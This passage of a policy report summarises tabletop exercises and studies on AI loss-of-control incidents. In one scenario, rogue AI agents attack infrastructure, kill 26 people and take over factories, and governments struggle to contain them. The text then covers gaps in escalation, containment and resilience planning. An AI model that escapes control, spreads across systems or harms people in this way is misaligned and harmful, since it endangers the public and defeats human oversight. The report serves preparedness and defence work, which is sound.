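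At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, but they didn't communicate and nobody knew their goals.

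The participants struggled most with who was responsible, because the best responses to the two suspects were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to get China's help locking down networks as fast as possible if the attacker was a rogue AI. A government that guessed wrong could start a war with the country whose help it needed. Hugging Face was also unsure who was responsible when it announced the July break-in.

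Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of essential infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attackers might have reached, and disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad.

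Once they knew about the AI, all four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and would presumably wreck hospital equipment. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a channel to China that both governments had set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks they needed to coordinate any of this. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines but couldn't agree.

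Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their judgement reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread across the world before anyone identified them. It isn't evidence that real agents could spread that far in a week. The exercise is better evidence about the government's plans, because officials who had worked on such decisions couldn't name a way to shut down selected systems quickly.

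In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a second exercise, about a pandemic, which they ran ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, which spreads worldwide while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

The participants disagreed about whether AI only adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on people who might misuse them, and how far security should be allowed to slow science and business. They gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning.

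### Preparing for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found gaps at every stage of a response. Governments and companies had no shared way to recognise an early loss of control, and they relied mostly on developers' own tests. Nobody had set clear thresholds for treating an incident as an emergency. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools might not be enough to contain an advanced AI, particularly if it gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

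Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, keep track of large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making developers report incidents. They also want developers to write escalation plans, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly.

Some of this was in place by late 2026, including the Californian and European reporting duties and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts. That rule is the kind of threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing, but it applies only within OpenAI and wouldn't help a cloud provider that discovered somebody else's AI on its servers. A duty to report an escape also doesn't give anyone the means to stop it.

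Preparation can reduce the damage even if nobody can stop the system quickly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how separate failures will combine. Adding fast, unpredictable agents to such systems makes this worse. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI said they had mature rules for autonomous agents.

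Jackson therefore treats resilience, the ability to withstand a disruption and recover from it, as a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. A country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could end up ahead of one that adopted it first. Resilience would also make an escaped AI easier to stop, because people could manage without the systems it was using while those were disconnected. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for a week could switch off its network rather than keep it running with the AI still on it.
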